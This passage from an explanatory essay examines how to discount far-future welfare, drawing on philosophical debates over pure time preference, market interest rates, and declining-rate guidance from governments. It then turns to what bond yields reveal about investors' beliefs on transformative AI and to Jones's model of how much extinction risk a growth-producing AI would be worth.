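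The conflict is easiest to see in an example. Imagine a world in which every even-numbered century is good and every odd-numbered one is bad, forever. Now make the first century good as well. One century has improved and none has got worse, so the new future should be better. But both futures contain infinitely many good centuries and infinitely many bad ones, so we can turn one into the other just by changing the order. If order doesn't matter, they are equally good. (This reorders infinitely many centuries at once. Diamond needed only swaps of two generations, because he also ruled out jumps in the ranking.)

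We have no reason to assume that humanity will last forever. With Stern's 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a gain of one unit a year for as long as humanity lasts has an expected value of 1,000 units, so we can compare different futures even with no pure time preference (ρ = 0). Koopmans himself said he had an ethical preference for treating generations neutrally.

The required sacrifice can still be very large, though. Suppose that people can give up income in one year only, and that they get back 2% of what they gave up every year after that. If η is 1 and the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, they should give up 95% of that year's income. Adding a ρ of 1% lowers this to 45%. Allowing for extinction therefore solves the mathematical problem, but we may still need something like Parfit's limit to solve the moral one.

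### Caring more about those nearer to us

Caney's argument assumes that if we care less about later people, we must think they have a lower moral status. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, answers that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people matter less in themselves. (The 𝛿 is another symbol for ρ, and the quoted phrase is Stern's.) Perhaps we can favour earlier generations in the same way.

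Arrow proposed that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight but should treat all distant generations alike. He cites a survey in which people gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away. He argues that because each generation favours itself and controls only what it hands to the next, successive generations will save about as much as if someone had discounted the whole future at a constant rate.

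Arrow's account might explain how much people save, but it doesn't show that people in the year 3000 matter less than people in 2500. In his account, each generation would like its successors to be fairer to those who come after them. Arrow also set aside irreversible investments, and extinction is irreversible. A generation that risks extinction makes that decision for every later generation, so only its own weights count. If it gives each later generation half the weight it gives itself, a billion years of later people still count for as much as half a billion years at full weight.

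Mogensen bases his version of the argument on family ties. The next generation are our children, the one after that are our grandchildren, and the relationship weakens with each one. Parfit had objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen disagrees because most of us would think it worse to steer a runaway trolley into our own child than into a stranger.

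Mogensen takes another of Parfit's objections more seriously. Parfit argues that being related to us can only add to someone's claim on us, so our descendants should never count for less than strangers alive today. At 1.5% a year, a descendant's welfare in 500 years would have a weight of 1/1,710. To justify that, we would have to care more about one of our own than about 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen finds this "clan loyalty" excessive.

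Kinship also gives us no reason to favour a stranger born in 2030 over a stranger born in 2300. Mogensen tries to solve this by taking the point of view of everyone alive now. He imagines three people drowning and two parents who can save two of them, but only by working together. Each parent has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Each parent has a special reason to save only one of the three, but together they have most reason to save both children. Every future person will descend from people alive now, who may likewise have reason, as a group, to favour the next generation.

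However, this doesn't allow steeper discounting. It is only an accident that everyone we know of is human. If we discovered people on another planet, we could ask how many of them one of us was worth, and the answer shouldn't depend on whether we had found them yet. Mogensen concludes that, leaving extinction risk aside, the discount factor should probably never fall below 1/500. At a constant rate of 1.5%, it would fall below that in about 420 years. With his floor, a billion years of later welfare still count for at least two million years of ours, and he accepts that we may have to make very great sacrifices.

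Beard and Kaczmarek argue from the fact that we can affect only the future. Nobody but us can help the people alive today, whereas people in 2300 can get help from everyone who lives between now and then. They compare this to two collapsed mineshafts joined by a tunnel that rescuers can use only to go from the first shaft to the second. Rescuers in the first shaft should give priority to the miners beside them, because no one from the second shaft can come back to help. If everyone cared equally about everyone they could reach, the miners in the second shaft would receive more care in total.

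This is a good reason to leave preventing a famine in 2300 mainly to the people of 2290, but it does not justify neglecting extinction, which nobody can reverse. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves think a preference for present welfare probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

### What markets can tell us

William Nordhaus, an economist who pioneered the modelling of climate policy, prefers to start from how people behave. He complained that Stern's low rate came from "the British utilitarian tradition", and he chose values that fit the returns people get on their savings. Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5%, while Stern set it at 0.1%, solely to account for the risk of extinction. With these values alone, Stern gives welfare in 100 years four times as much weight as Nordhaus does, and welfare in 500 years 1,100 times as much. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues,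 2018) gives overall discount rates of 1.4% for Stern and 4.5% for Nordhaus, so the growth term accounts for more than half of the difference.

Nordhaus's approach has some attractions. A government that uses a much lower discount rate than its citizens do is imposing its own ethics on them. It may also waste their money, because if capital earns 5% elsewhere, a public project that earns 2% will leave our grandchildren poorer than they could have been.

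But this argument is about how to help our grandchildren, and someone with a ρ of zero can accept it completely. It also assumes that they will be alive to inherit the proceeds, and no investment fund can compensate people for extinction. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, makes a similar mistake about AI policy. It criticises longtermists for wanting a zero discount rate and says that discounting reflects inflation, opportunity costs and the risk that a benefit never arrives, but none of these is a reason to give less weight to welfare that does arrive.

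We can't infer ρ from a market return either, because the return also depends on η. If growth is 1.5%, an interest rate of 4.5% fits ρ = 1.5% and η = 2 just as well as ρ = 0 and η = 3. The higher η has awkward implications. As Beard and Kaczmarek recount, Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor pointed out that with η = 3 it would be worth taking money from a rich person to give to someone a fifth as rich, even if more than 99% of it were lost on the way. They asked whether Nordhaus wanted huge transfers from rich to poor today.

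Market returns also vary. In 1972 the American government told its agencies to use a discount rate of 10%, and in 1992 it lowered the rate to 7%, basing both figures on studies of corporate investment. Yet Arrow notes that short-term treasury bills, which are almost free of risk, earned an average of 1% after inflation between 1889 and 1978. All of these rates come from deals among living people, most of whom are saving for themselves or their children, and people born in 2300 can't take part. If voters care little about future people, a government may have to take that into account, but the voters' indifference isn't evidence that future people matter less.

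### What do the experts recommend?

Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on discounting, nearly all of them economists. They asked which values suited public projects with effects more than a century ahead. The most common answer for ρ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. These results contradict the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had reported a broad consensus on a rate at or near zero.

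Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers the same questions. Of the 46 they found with relevant publications, 29 replied, but only 14 gave a figure for ρ. The median was 0.075%, though with so few answers, a different set of respondents could have changed it noticeably. A few philosophers gave high rates, and one wrote that we may, and often must, give more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us".

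Some of the positive answers may not reflect pure time preference. One economist suggested about 0.2% to account for the risk of catastrophe, and people who reject pure time preference also accept that reason for discounting.

Both groups gave a mean overall discount rate of 2.27%. The philosophers chose a lower ρ but a higher η, and these differences roughly cancel out when incomes are growing. Nesje and colleagues put both sets of medians into a climate model and estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $219 using the philosophers' values and $227 using the economists'. However, the growth term does not apply to whether people will exist at all, so for extinction nothing offsets the difference in ρ.

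| Whose rate | ρ | Weight after 100 years | After 500 years | After 5,000 years | Whole future, in present years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers' median | 0.075% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.024 | 1,333 |
| Stern (extinction risk only) | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.0067 | 1,000 |
| Economists' median | 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.082 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 200 |
| Arrow | 1% | 0.37 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 100 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 0.22 | 0.00055 | 3 × 10⁻³³ | 67 |

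The last column is 1/ρ, the value of an endless future at today's level of welfare, measured in present years. At Nordhaus's rate, that future is worth 67 years. The choice of ρ doesn't affect the risk cutoff if a singularity would improve life at once, because ρ then cancels, but it matters a great deal when we compare losses now with gains in the far future.

### A billion years against one

In Ord's example, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts for only e^(−5)/0.01, or about 0.67, of a year of such damage today at ρ = 1%. Half of that comes from the first 69 years of damage and 99% from the first 460. The rest of the billion years contributes the last 1%, so damage lasting five centuries counts for almost as much as damage lasting a billion years.

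The result is very sensitive to the rate. The damage is equivalent to 607 present years at 0.1%, 16 years at 0.5%, and 13 days at Nordhaus's 1.5%. The break-even rate, at which the damage equals one present year, is about 0.93%.

A civilisation expanding through space would grow fast enough to make up for the discounting, but only for a while. If its resources grow with the cube of time, t³, as in Tarsney's model, their yearly growth rate is 3/t, which is 3% after 100 years, 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000 years. As long as growth is faster than ρ, each year counts for more than the one before, even after discounting. Because growth keeps slowing while ρ stays constant, this eventually reverses. At ρ = 1%, it does so after 300 years. By year 5,000 the civilisation is about 4,600 times as large as it was in year 300, but each unit of its welfare is discounted so heavily that the whole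 year counts for less than a trillionth as much as year 300.

A lower discount rate ρ only postpones the turning point, which always comes after 3/ρ years. Expanding faster doesn't prevent it either. Doubling the speed makes the civilisation eight times as large at every date, but 208 years of discounting at 1% a year cancel that out. To keep pace with discounting, total welfare would have to grow by 1% a year forever, or 22,000-fold every thousand years. Nothing can travel faster than light, so a civilisation growing at that rate would soon need more matter and energy than it could reach.

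The outcome would be different if the discount factor had a floor, as Mogensen proposes. Once the factor fell to 1/500, it would stay there, and the value of each year would keep growing with the cube of time.

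## Which discount rate applies when growth may explode?

A singularity could greatly increase the other part of the Ramsey rule, the growth term ηg, which accounts for later people being richer. This term is normally a few per cent a year and changes slowly. If AI made the economy grow several times as fast, ηg would make up most of the consumption discount rate, whatever one thinks about pure time preference.

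### Extra money in a world of plenty

Suppose η is 2 and ρ is zero. If consumption grows at 2% a year, the growth term is 4%, and an extra pound in 30 years is worth 30p today. If consumption grows at 10% a year, the growth term is 20%. In 30 years people will be about 20 times as rich as we are now, so an extra pound will do them only a four-hundredth as much good and is worth a quarter of a penny today. An investment would have to return about 400 times its cost over the 30 years to do as much good as spending the money now.

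With an economic singularity, the discount rate has no upper limit. In the earlier example, the economy's doublings take 20 years, then 10, then 5, and so on. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth 50p after 20 years, 25p after 30, 12.5p after 35 and nothing by year 40.

These calculations assume that everyone alive at the same time is equally rich. Parfit objected that some later people may be no better off than we are, and that we should not discount their interests just because their neighbours are rich. If some people in the fast-growing economy still had today's incomes, an extra pound would do them as much good as it does us. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that their rich contemporaries could help them at much less cost than we could. That reply gets stronger as the rich get richer, but the poor benefit only if the rich share.

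### The price of a life rises too

Explosive growth gives us no more reason to discount extinction than ordinary growth does, even if we insist on measuring lives in money.

Suppose a year of life benefits people in 30 years as much as it benefits us, but an extra pound benefits them only 1/400 as much. They would then pay 400 times as many pounds for that year as we would. Discounting at 20% for 30 years divides that amount by 400, so its present value equals that of a year of life today. If their lives are better than ours, the present value is higher.

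Using the 20% rate while keeping the price of a life at today's level is a mistake. Whether utility has a ceiling partly determines how much better later lives could be, and it also strongly affects the risk cutoff.

### A small chance of explosive growth

Putting average expected growth into the Ramsey rule can mislead when nobody knows whether growth will explode. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 10% growth and a 90% chance of 2% growth. Average growth is 2.8%, which with η = 2 would give a discount rate of 5.6%.

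But the discount rate should reflect the average value of the extra pound. In 30 years it is worth 30p if growth is slow and a quarter of a penny if growth is fast, or 27p on average. That corresponds to a rate of 4.3%, barely higher than the 4% that would apply if explosive growth were impossible. Even if the chance of explosive growth were 50%, the rate would be 6.3%, whereas using average growth would give 12%.

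An extra pound in 2056 is useful mainly if growth hasn't exploded by then, so that case largely determines its value today. Someone deciding whether to build a sea wall that will save money in 2056 should therefore discount the savings at close to the ordinary rate, unless they are very confident that a singularity will make everyone rich by then.

### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

The economist Martin Weitzman made a general argument of this kind in 1998. He said that if we are unsure which constant discount rate is correct, we should average the discount factors rather than the rates. Tarsney treats uncertainty about the rate at which events might undo our efforts in the same way. Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%.

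| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.0067 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0034 | 1.1% |

After 10 years, the 1% and 7% cases both contribute substantially to the average discount factor. After 100 years, the 7% case contributes almost nothing, so the equivalent rate falls towards 1%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give a benefit in 100 years a tenth of the weight it should have, and one in 500 years less than a millionth.

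The equivalent rate declines like this only if the true rate stays fixed once it is set. If the true rate switched at random between 1% and 7% every year, the high and low years would average out, and the equivalent rate would be about 3.96% at every horizon. Actual growth and interest rates fall between these two cases, since they can stay high or low for decades but not necessarily forever. The longer they tend to stay high or low, the faster the equivalent rate declines.

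The uncertainty also has to be about a fact. In 2001 Weitzman applied his method to the discount rates recommended by more than 2,000 economists he had surveyed. Some of them probably disagreed about growth or the return on capital, and future events may show who was right. But if they disagreed about ethics, no future event will resolve the disagreement, and averaging their answers is only a compromise.

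### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the same reasoning seems to give the opposite result if we compare sums of money in the future instead of the present.

Suppose a project costs £1 now and pays £50 in 100 years, and the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Multiplying the £50 by Weitzman's average factor gives a present value of £9.20, so the project looks excellent. But if we put the £1 in the bank instead, it grows to £2.72 at 1% or £1,097 at 7%. The average is £550, which makes the project look terrible. Turning £1 into £550 in a century takes a rate of 6.3%, and this equivalent rate *rises* with the horizon, towards 7%.

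The two methods disagree because Weitzman's assumes that a pound today is equally valuable whichever interest rate turns out to be right, while Gollier's assumes this of a pound in 100 years. To compare them properly, we have to ask how much good the money does under each interest rate.

In a simple case, η is 1, ρ is zero and consumption grows at the rate of interest. At 7%, people in 100 years will be 1,097 times as rich as we are, so the £1,097 in the bank will do them only as much good as £1 does us. At 1%, they will be 2.72 times as rich, so the £2.72 in the bank is again worth £1 to us. The project's £50 is worth £18.39 to us if growth is slow and less than 5p if it is fast, which averages about £9.20, as Weitzman said.

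Gollier and Weitzman showed in 2010 that this holds more generally. If people save sensibly and changes in the return on capital are permanent, the right discount rate falls towards its lowest possible value as the horizon lengthens. The exact path depends on η and on how people adjust their saving.

### What governments assume

The British Treasury adopted a schedule of declining discount rates in 2003, mainly because of uncertainty about the future. The rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years and then fell in steps, reaching 1% after 300 years. On this schedule, a benefit of £1 million in 500 years is worth about £190 today, compared with 3p at a constant 3.5%.

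The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the American government's guidance on evaluating regulations, tells agencies to discount at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate was roughly what government bonds had earned after inflation over the previous 30 years, and the higher one was what private capital had earned before tax. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced them with a single rate of 2%, because bond yields had fallen, and added declining rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to withdraw the new version and restore the old one.

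| Guidance | Rate | How far ahead | Growth assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2003 schedule | 3.5%, falling to 1% | More than 300 years | 2% a year |
| UK, Freeman and Groom's review | 3% to begin with | Standard rates for 125 years only | 1.5% a year |
| US, 2003 version, restored in 2025 | 3% and 7% | No fixed limit, with an optional lower rate for effects on later generations | None stated, but based on past returns |
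| US, 2023 version, withdrawn in 2025 | 2%, falling to about 1% | About 150 years | None stated for the 2% rate, which comes from past bond yields |

None of these headline rates, including the 3% that Britain now uses, allows for explosive growth. Raising Freeman and Groom's growth figure from 1.5% to 10% and changing nothing else would add 10.6 percentage points to the discount rate, because η is 1.25. A £100 benefit in 30 years would then be worth about £2 today instead of £41.

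The American rates are based on investors' past returns, so they would respond to AI only some time after investors did. If investors already expect a singularity, that expectation might appear first in today's interest rates.

### Boom and doom both raise interest rates

A government bond is a loan to the state, and its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until repayment. The real yield is that return after inflation.

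Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that long-term real yields would be high if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People have little reason to save if they expect to be very rich or dead, and those who expect to be rich may also want to borrow against their future income. Fewer people would then want to lend, so borrowers would have to offer more interest. With η = 1 and ρ = 1%, certain growth of 30% a year would mean a real interest rate of 31%, compared with 3% at 2% growth.

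To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a simple model in which transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, rising in steps to 4%. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%. The model's 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. The increase depends heavily on when people expect AI to arrive:

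| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (their main case) | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Whether people expect the AI to be safe hardly affects the rate. In the main case, the rate is 5.8% if the AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. Either way, a 30-year bond is useful mainly if transformative AI has not arrived by the time it pays out, and the chance of that is about 37% in the main case. If the AI has arrived, the bondholder is probably either dead or so rich that the money makes little difference. A bond with only a 37% chance of being useful has to pay about 3.5 percentage points more a year.

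The actual 30-year real yield on American government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or were badly wrong. The researchers preferred the first explanation because of the efficient market hypothesis (the "EMH" in their title), which says that prices already reflect all public information.

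### Does growth really raise interest rates?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) checked this link in a longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, using professional forecasts from 89 countries. They compared changes in expected ten-year growth with changes in real interest rates. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point. This supports the direction of their argument, but the effect is about half as strong as in their model, which uses η = 1. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the changes in interest rates. Ordinary forecasts differ by a few points at most, so they cannot show what would happen if people expected growth of 30%.

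The evidence on extinction is more indirect, because no one has measured how interest rates respond to extinction risk, but there is some evidence on how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

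These people expected to die while the world went on without them. A catastrophe that leaves survivors may have the opposite effect, because someone who fears a war or an economic collapse has good reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that such fears tend to lower interest rates. An investor who thinks AI may cause chaos will behave differently from one who thinks it may kill everyone.

### Would investors act on the belief?

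Perhaps most investors have never thought seriously about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who bets against the market believes they have noticed something others have missed. They add that some prominent investors do take the idea seriously, such as Masayoshi Son, who raised $100 billion for a fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But a few such investors cannot set prices in a bond market worth many trillions of dollars unless they are willing and able to bet enormous sums.

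Chow and colleagues estimate that if long-term real rates ought to be three percentage points higher, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against American government bonds. But yields can fall for years before they rise, and a lender may force an investor to close the bet in the meantime. The bet never pays if AI kills everyone before other investors change their minds, and if AI makes everyone rich, the winnings arrive when an extra dollar is worth very little.

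Borrowing to spend now avoids having to wait for other investors to agree. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will die next year, and you expect the same income as now if you survive. You should then be willing to borrow at any interest rate below 100%, because you have only an even chance of having to repay. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow to fund work on AI safety. But few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the rate a government pays.

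### Reasons to save for the boom

People who expect explosive growth might want to save *more*. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that growth can take different forms, including new products. If AI made it possible to buy an extra fifty years of healthy life, money after the singularity could be extremely useful, even to someone who was already rich. Chow and colleagues accept that a boom would not raise interest rates if new goods kept the value of an extra dollar high, which they could, or if people cared only about how their consumption compares with other people's. In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise rates.

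Investors may also worry that AI will make them poorer. If you expect it to halve your income over the next 30 years, then with η = 2 an extra dollar in 30 years will do you four times as much good as one today, and you would be willing to lend at a real rate of *minus* 4.6% a year. If enough savers are in this position, bond yields could fall even while the economy as a whole is booming.

Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for interest rates, depending on their assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households' control over AI labour will depend on how wealthy they are when it arrives. Interest rates rise substantially in this model, even though households compete to save, which might be expected to lower rates. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*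 (2026), the safe interest rate falls to almost zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. In that model, AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, and buyers of safe bonds may miss out.

Chow and colleagues argued that inequality would make little difference, because the rich have more influence on prices and growth of 30% would benefit everyone. Maresca's second model is a good reason to doubt this. The rich may have most of the money, but the people deciding whether to buy one more government bond are not necessarily rich.

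### What happens when a new model comes out?

One way to test what investors believe about AI is to see how bond yields move on news about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Yields *fell* around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this could be a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance would produce a movement this large about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release. Over 30 days on either side, it would do so 13% of the time, so the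 evidence for the longer period is weak.

Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether forecasts on the website Metaculus for the arrival of general AI then moved earlier or later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases after which the forecasts moved earlier, and yields did not change significantly around the other 13. The result for the 17 releases held when they left out any single date and when they controlled for economic news, but it sometimes became statistically insignificant when they left out two or three dates.

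On the simplest version of Chow and colleagues' argument, we would expect yields to rise, but they fell. In a standard model, the fall implies that each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that chance add up to 2.9 points. Unless other news kept raising it, the chance must have been at least 2.9% a year in 2022, or almost 60% over 30 years. A chance that high is hard to reconcile with the low yields of the time.

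Andrews and Farboodi regard the model's assumptions as restrictive. They also found that ordinary bonds became more valuable relative to inflation-linked bonds with the same repayment date. Investors would have no use for either kind if they were dead or already had everything, so a change in the chance of those outcomes should not affect the bonds' relative price. Something else must have changed too, although the result is only marginally significant.

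The Two Cents' economics newsletter post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* raises the possibility that yields are falling for reasons other than pessimism about growth. Good news about AI might make rich people richer, and they tend to save more of their income. It might also make government debt safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax revenue. But if investors had come to think American debt was safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of that.

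The choice of models also matters. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Since open and closed models use much the same technology, investors may be reacting to who will profit from it. The release dates may also have coincided with other events that moved the bond market.

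### What yields in 2026 can show

Very high real yields would be hard to explain unless investors' expectations had changed dramatically, and so far they do not seem to have. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026), the economist David Beckworth and Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. Their absence from interest rates is good evidence that the investors who set bond prices are not confident that AI will soon make them rich or kill them. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and real rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

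Real yields are much weaker evidence about smaller probabilities. A 10% chance of transformative AI within about 20 years would raise them by only half a percentage point. The American 30-year real yield rose by about two points in 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues think inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks were the likely causes. So no one could tell from yields whether investors had started or stopped believing in a 10% chance. If 15% of such transitions ended in extinction, as the model assumes, a 10% chance of transformative AI would still mean a 1.5% chance that everyone dies.

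If yields rise, we can't tell from that alone whether investors expect prosperity or extinction. They may expect neither, because heavy borrowing by companies building data centres and large government deficits also push interest rates up. Falling yields are just as ambiguous, since investors might be losing faith in AI or worrying that it will take their jobs.

Investors can also be wrong. Forecasters with excellent records underestimated how soon AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and bond traders have had no more practice at predicting a singularity. Few bonds last longer than 30 or 50 years. Even if we could infer from bond prices exactly how likely investors thought extinction was, we couldn't use those prices to work out how bad it would be, because nobody buys bonds on behalf of people who will live thousands of years from now.

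## How much extinction risk would a singularity be worth?

How much risk a singularity would be worth depends on how losing everything compares with becoming richer, which bond prices don't measure. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, makes this comparison using estimates of how people trade money against small risks of death. These estimates imply that the average American values a year of life at about $250,000, or about six times the roughly $40,000 they consume in a year.

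Jones uses this figure in two models of a society deciding whether to use a dangerous AI. He leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the AI is less dangerous.

### Ten per cent growth at a one per cent risk

In the simple model, AI raises growth to g = 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, but each year of use has a probability h of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to use it. People survive with probability e^(−hT), and if they do, their consumption ends up e^(gT) times as high as before and stays there forever.

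Suppose they are considering one more year. Let u(c) be the welfare of a person who consumes c, and u′(c) the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption. Another year of growth would add g × c × u′(c) to each person's welfare in every later year, while the extra risk would cost h × u(c) in expectation. To get totals for the whole future, we multiply both amounts by N/ρ, where N is the size of the population. That cannot change which of the two is larger, so N and ρ drop out. Society should stop when the gain equals the loss:

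u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/h

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is six today and rises as people get richer, because they benefit less from extra consumption.

For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger happen at once. Spreading them over T years would not change the stopping point, because each year people would still choose between a permanent gain in consumption and a small chance of losing everything.

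If h is 1%, g/h is 10, so people should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on η. With today's consumption set to 1, welfare u(c) is 6 + ln c when η is 1. A year of life is then also worth 6 + ln c years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold. When η is 2, u(c) is 7 − 1/c and a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

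| η | Years of use at h = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

A society with η = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a rise in living standards about as large as the gap between the poorest countries and the United States. With η = 2, it would stop after less than five years.

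If h is 2%, g/h is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever η is. The same is true for any yearly risk above the break-even point of 1.67%. Below that point, η determines when society should stop.

Jones says that the 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up", and the results change quickly between them. With η = 1 and a yearly risk of 1.5%, society would use the AI for less than seven years and accept a total extinction risk of 10%. Safer technology can lead to more total risk because society would use it for longer. At 0.5% a year, the same society would use the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%.

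These are the choices of someone with average American consumption. People who consume less have more to gain, and Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble. With η = 2 and h = 1%, someone who consumes half the average would want to use the AI for 11 years, at a total risk of 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to use it at all. Even at h = 2%, the poorer person would want to use it for five years.

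But the formula gives absurd results for the very poor. With η = 2, u(c) is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that people in the poorest countries would be better off dead. The formula may describe how Americans trade money against risk, but it can't be used to value every human life.

### When does discounting cancel?

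The simple model is a special case of the earlier rule that the risk cutoff is 1 − 1/k. With η = 1, a 55-fold rise in consumption raises welfare from 6 to 10, so k is 1.67 and the cutoff is 40%. Jones's society accepts only 33% because it chooses the best time to stop, and at the cutoff the whole gamble would be no better than never starting.

Ord found the general rule after noticing that ρ had cancelled in Jones's model. The rule holds for any path of the discount factor over time, so a declining rate or a floor like the one Mogensen proposes would give the same cutoff. It also holds whether we add up everyone's welfare or average it at each date. But it requires that the future be finite, that extinction have a value of zero, that k be the same at every date, and that the choice leave later population and risks unchanged if humanity survives.

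If the timing changes, k is no longer the same at every date. If the gains start late, people who discount more have a lower cutoff, as in the earlier example. But if the gains start immediately and then shrink relative to what would have happened anyway, people who discount more have a higher cutoff, because they care less about the later years, when the gamble makes little difference. The gains in Jones's richer model shrink this way.

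### What infinite consumption is worth

The richer model allows for an economic singularity in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Whether this is infinitely good depends on η.

When η is above 1, utility is bounded and approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. With η = 2, the average American's welfare is 6 today. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, multiplying consumption by 100 raises it to 6.99, and infinite consumption raises it to 7, so life after the singularity would be only a sixth better than it is now. With η = 3, the ceiling is 6.5, so life could improve by only 8%.

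When η is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and the singularity has infinite value. The risk cutoff is then 100%, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics uses values of η above 1.

To show what happens when η is close to 1, he uses η = 1.01. The ceiling on welfare is then 106, almost 18 times today's level of 6. But people would have to consume about 10³⁰ times as much as they do now to get halfway from 6 to 106. A cutoff calculated for infinite consumption at η = 1.01 therefore has little relevance to any economy that could exist. At η = 2, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in consumption is almost as good as an infinite one.

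### A head start on ordinary growth

In the richer model, consumption also grows without AI, at 2% a year. With η = 2, people who forgo the AI have welfare of 7 − e^(−0.02t) after t years, which approaches the same ceiling of 7, but more slowly. The singularity therefore raises welfare by 17% at first, but by only 6% after 50 years and 2% after 100.

Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, so population growth offsets some of the discounting. The effective discount rate is ρ − b + m, where b is the yearly birth rate and m the yearly death rate. He sets the effective rate at 2% and the death rate at 1%.

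With η = 2, the singularity gives welfare of 7 forever, which at an effective discount rate of 2% is worth 7/0.02 = 350 per person alive today. Without AI, people start 1 unit below this ceiling, and growth reduces the shortfall by 2% a year. Discounting reduces it by another 2% a year, so the total shortfall is 1/0.04 = 25, and forgoing the AI is worth 350 − 25 = 325. The cutoff for extinction risk from the singularity is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. If AI raised growth to 10% instead, the shortfall would be 1/0.12 = 8.3 and the cutoff would be 4.9%.

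For any η above 1, writing r for the effective discount rate and v for today's value of a year of life, the cutoff for a singularity is

1/(1 + (η − 1)v) × r/(r + (η − 1)g)

The first fraction is the gap between today's welfare and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. The second adjusts for the growth that would have closed the gap anyway. With η = 3, the cutoff is 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%.

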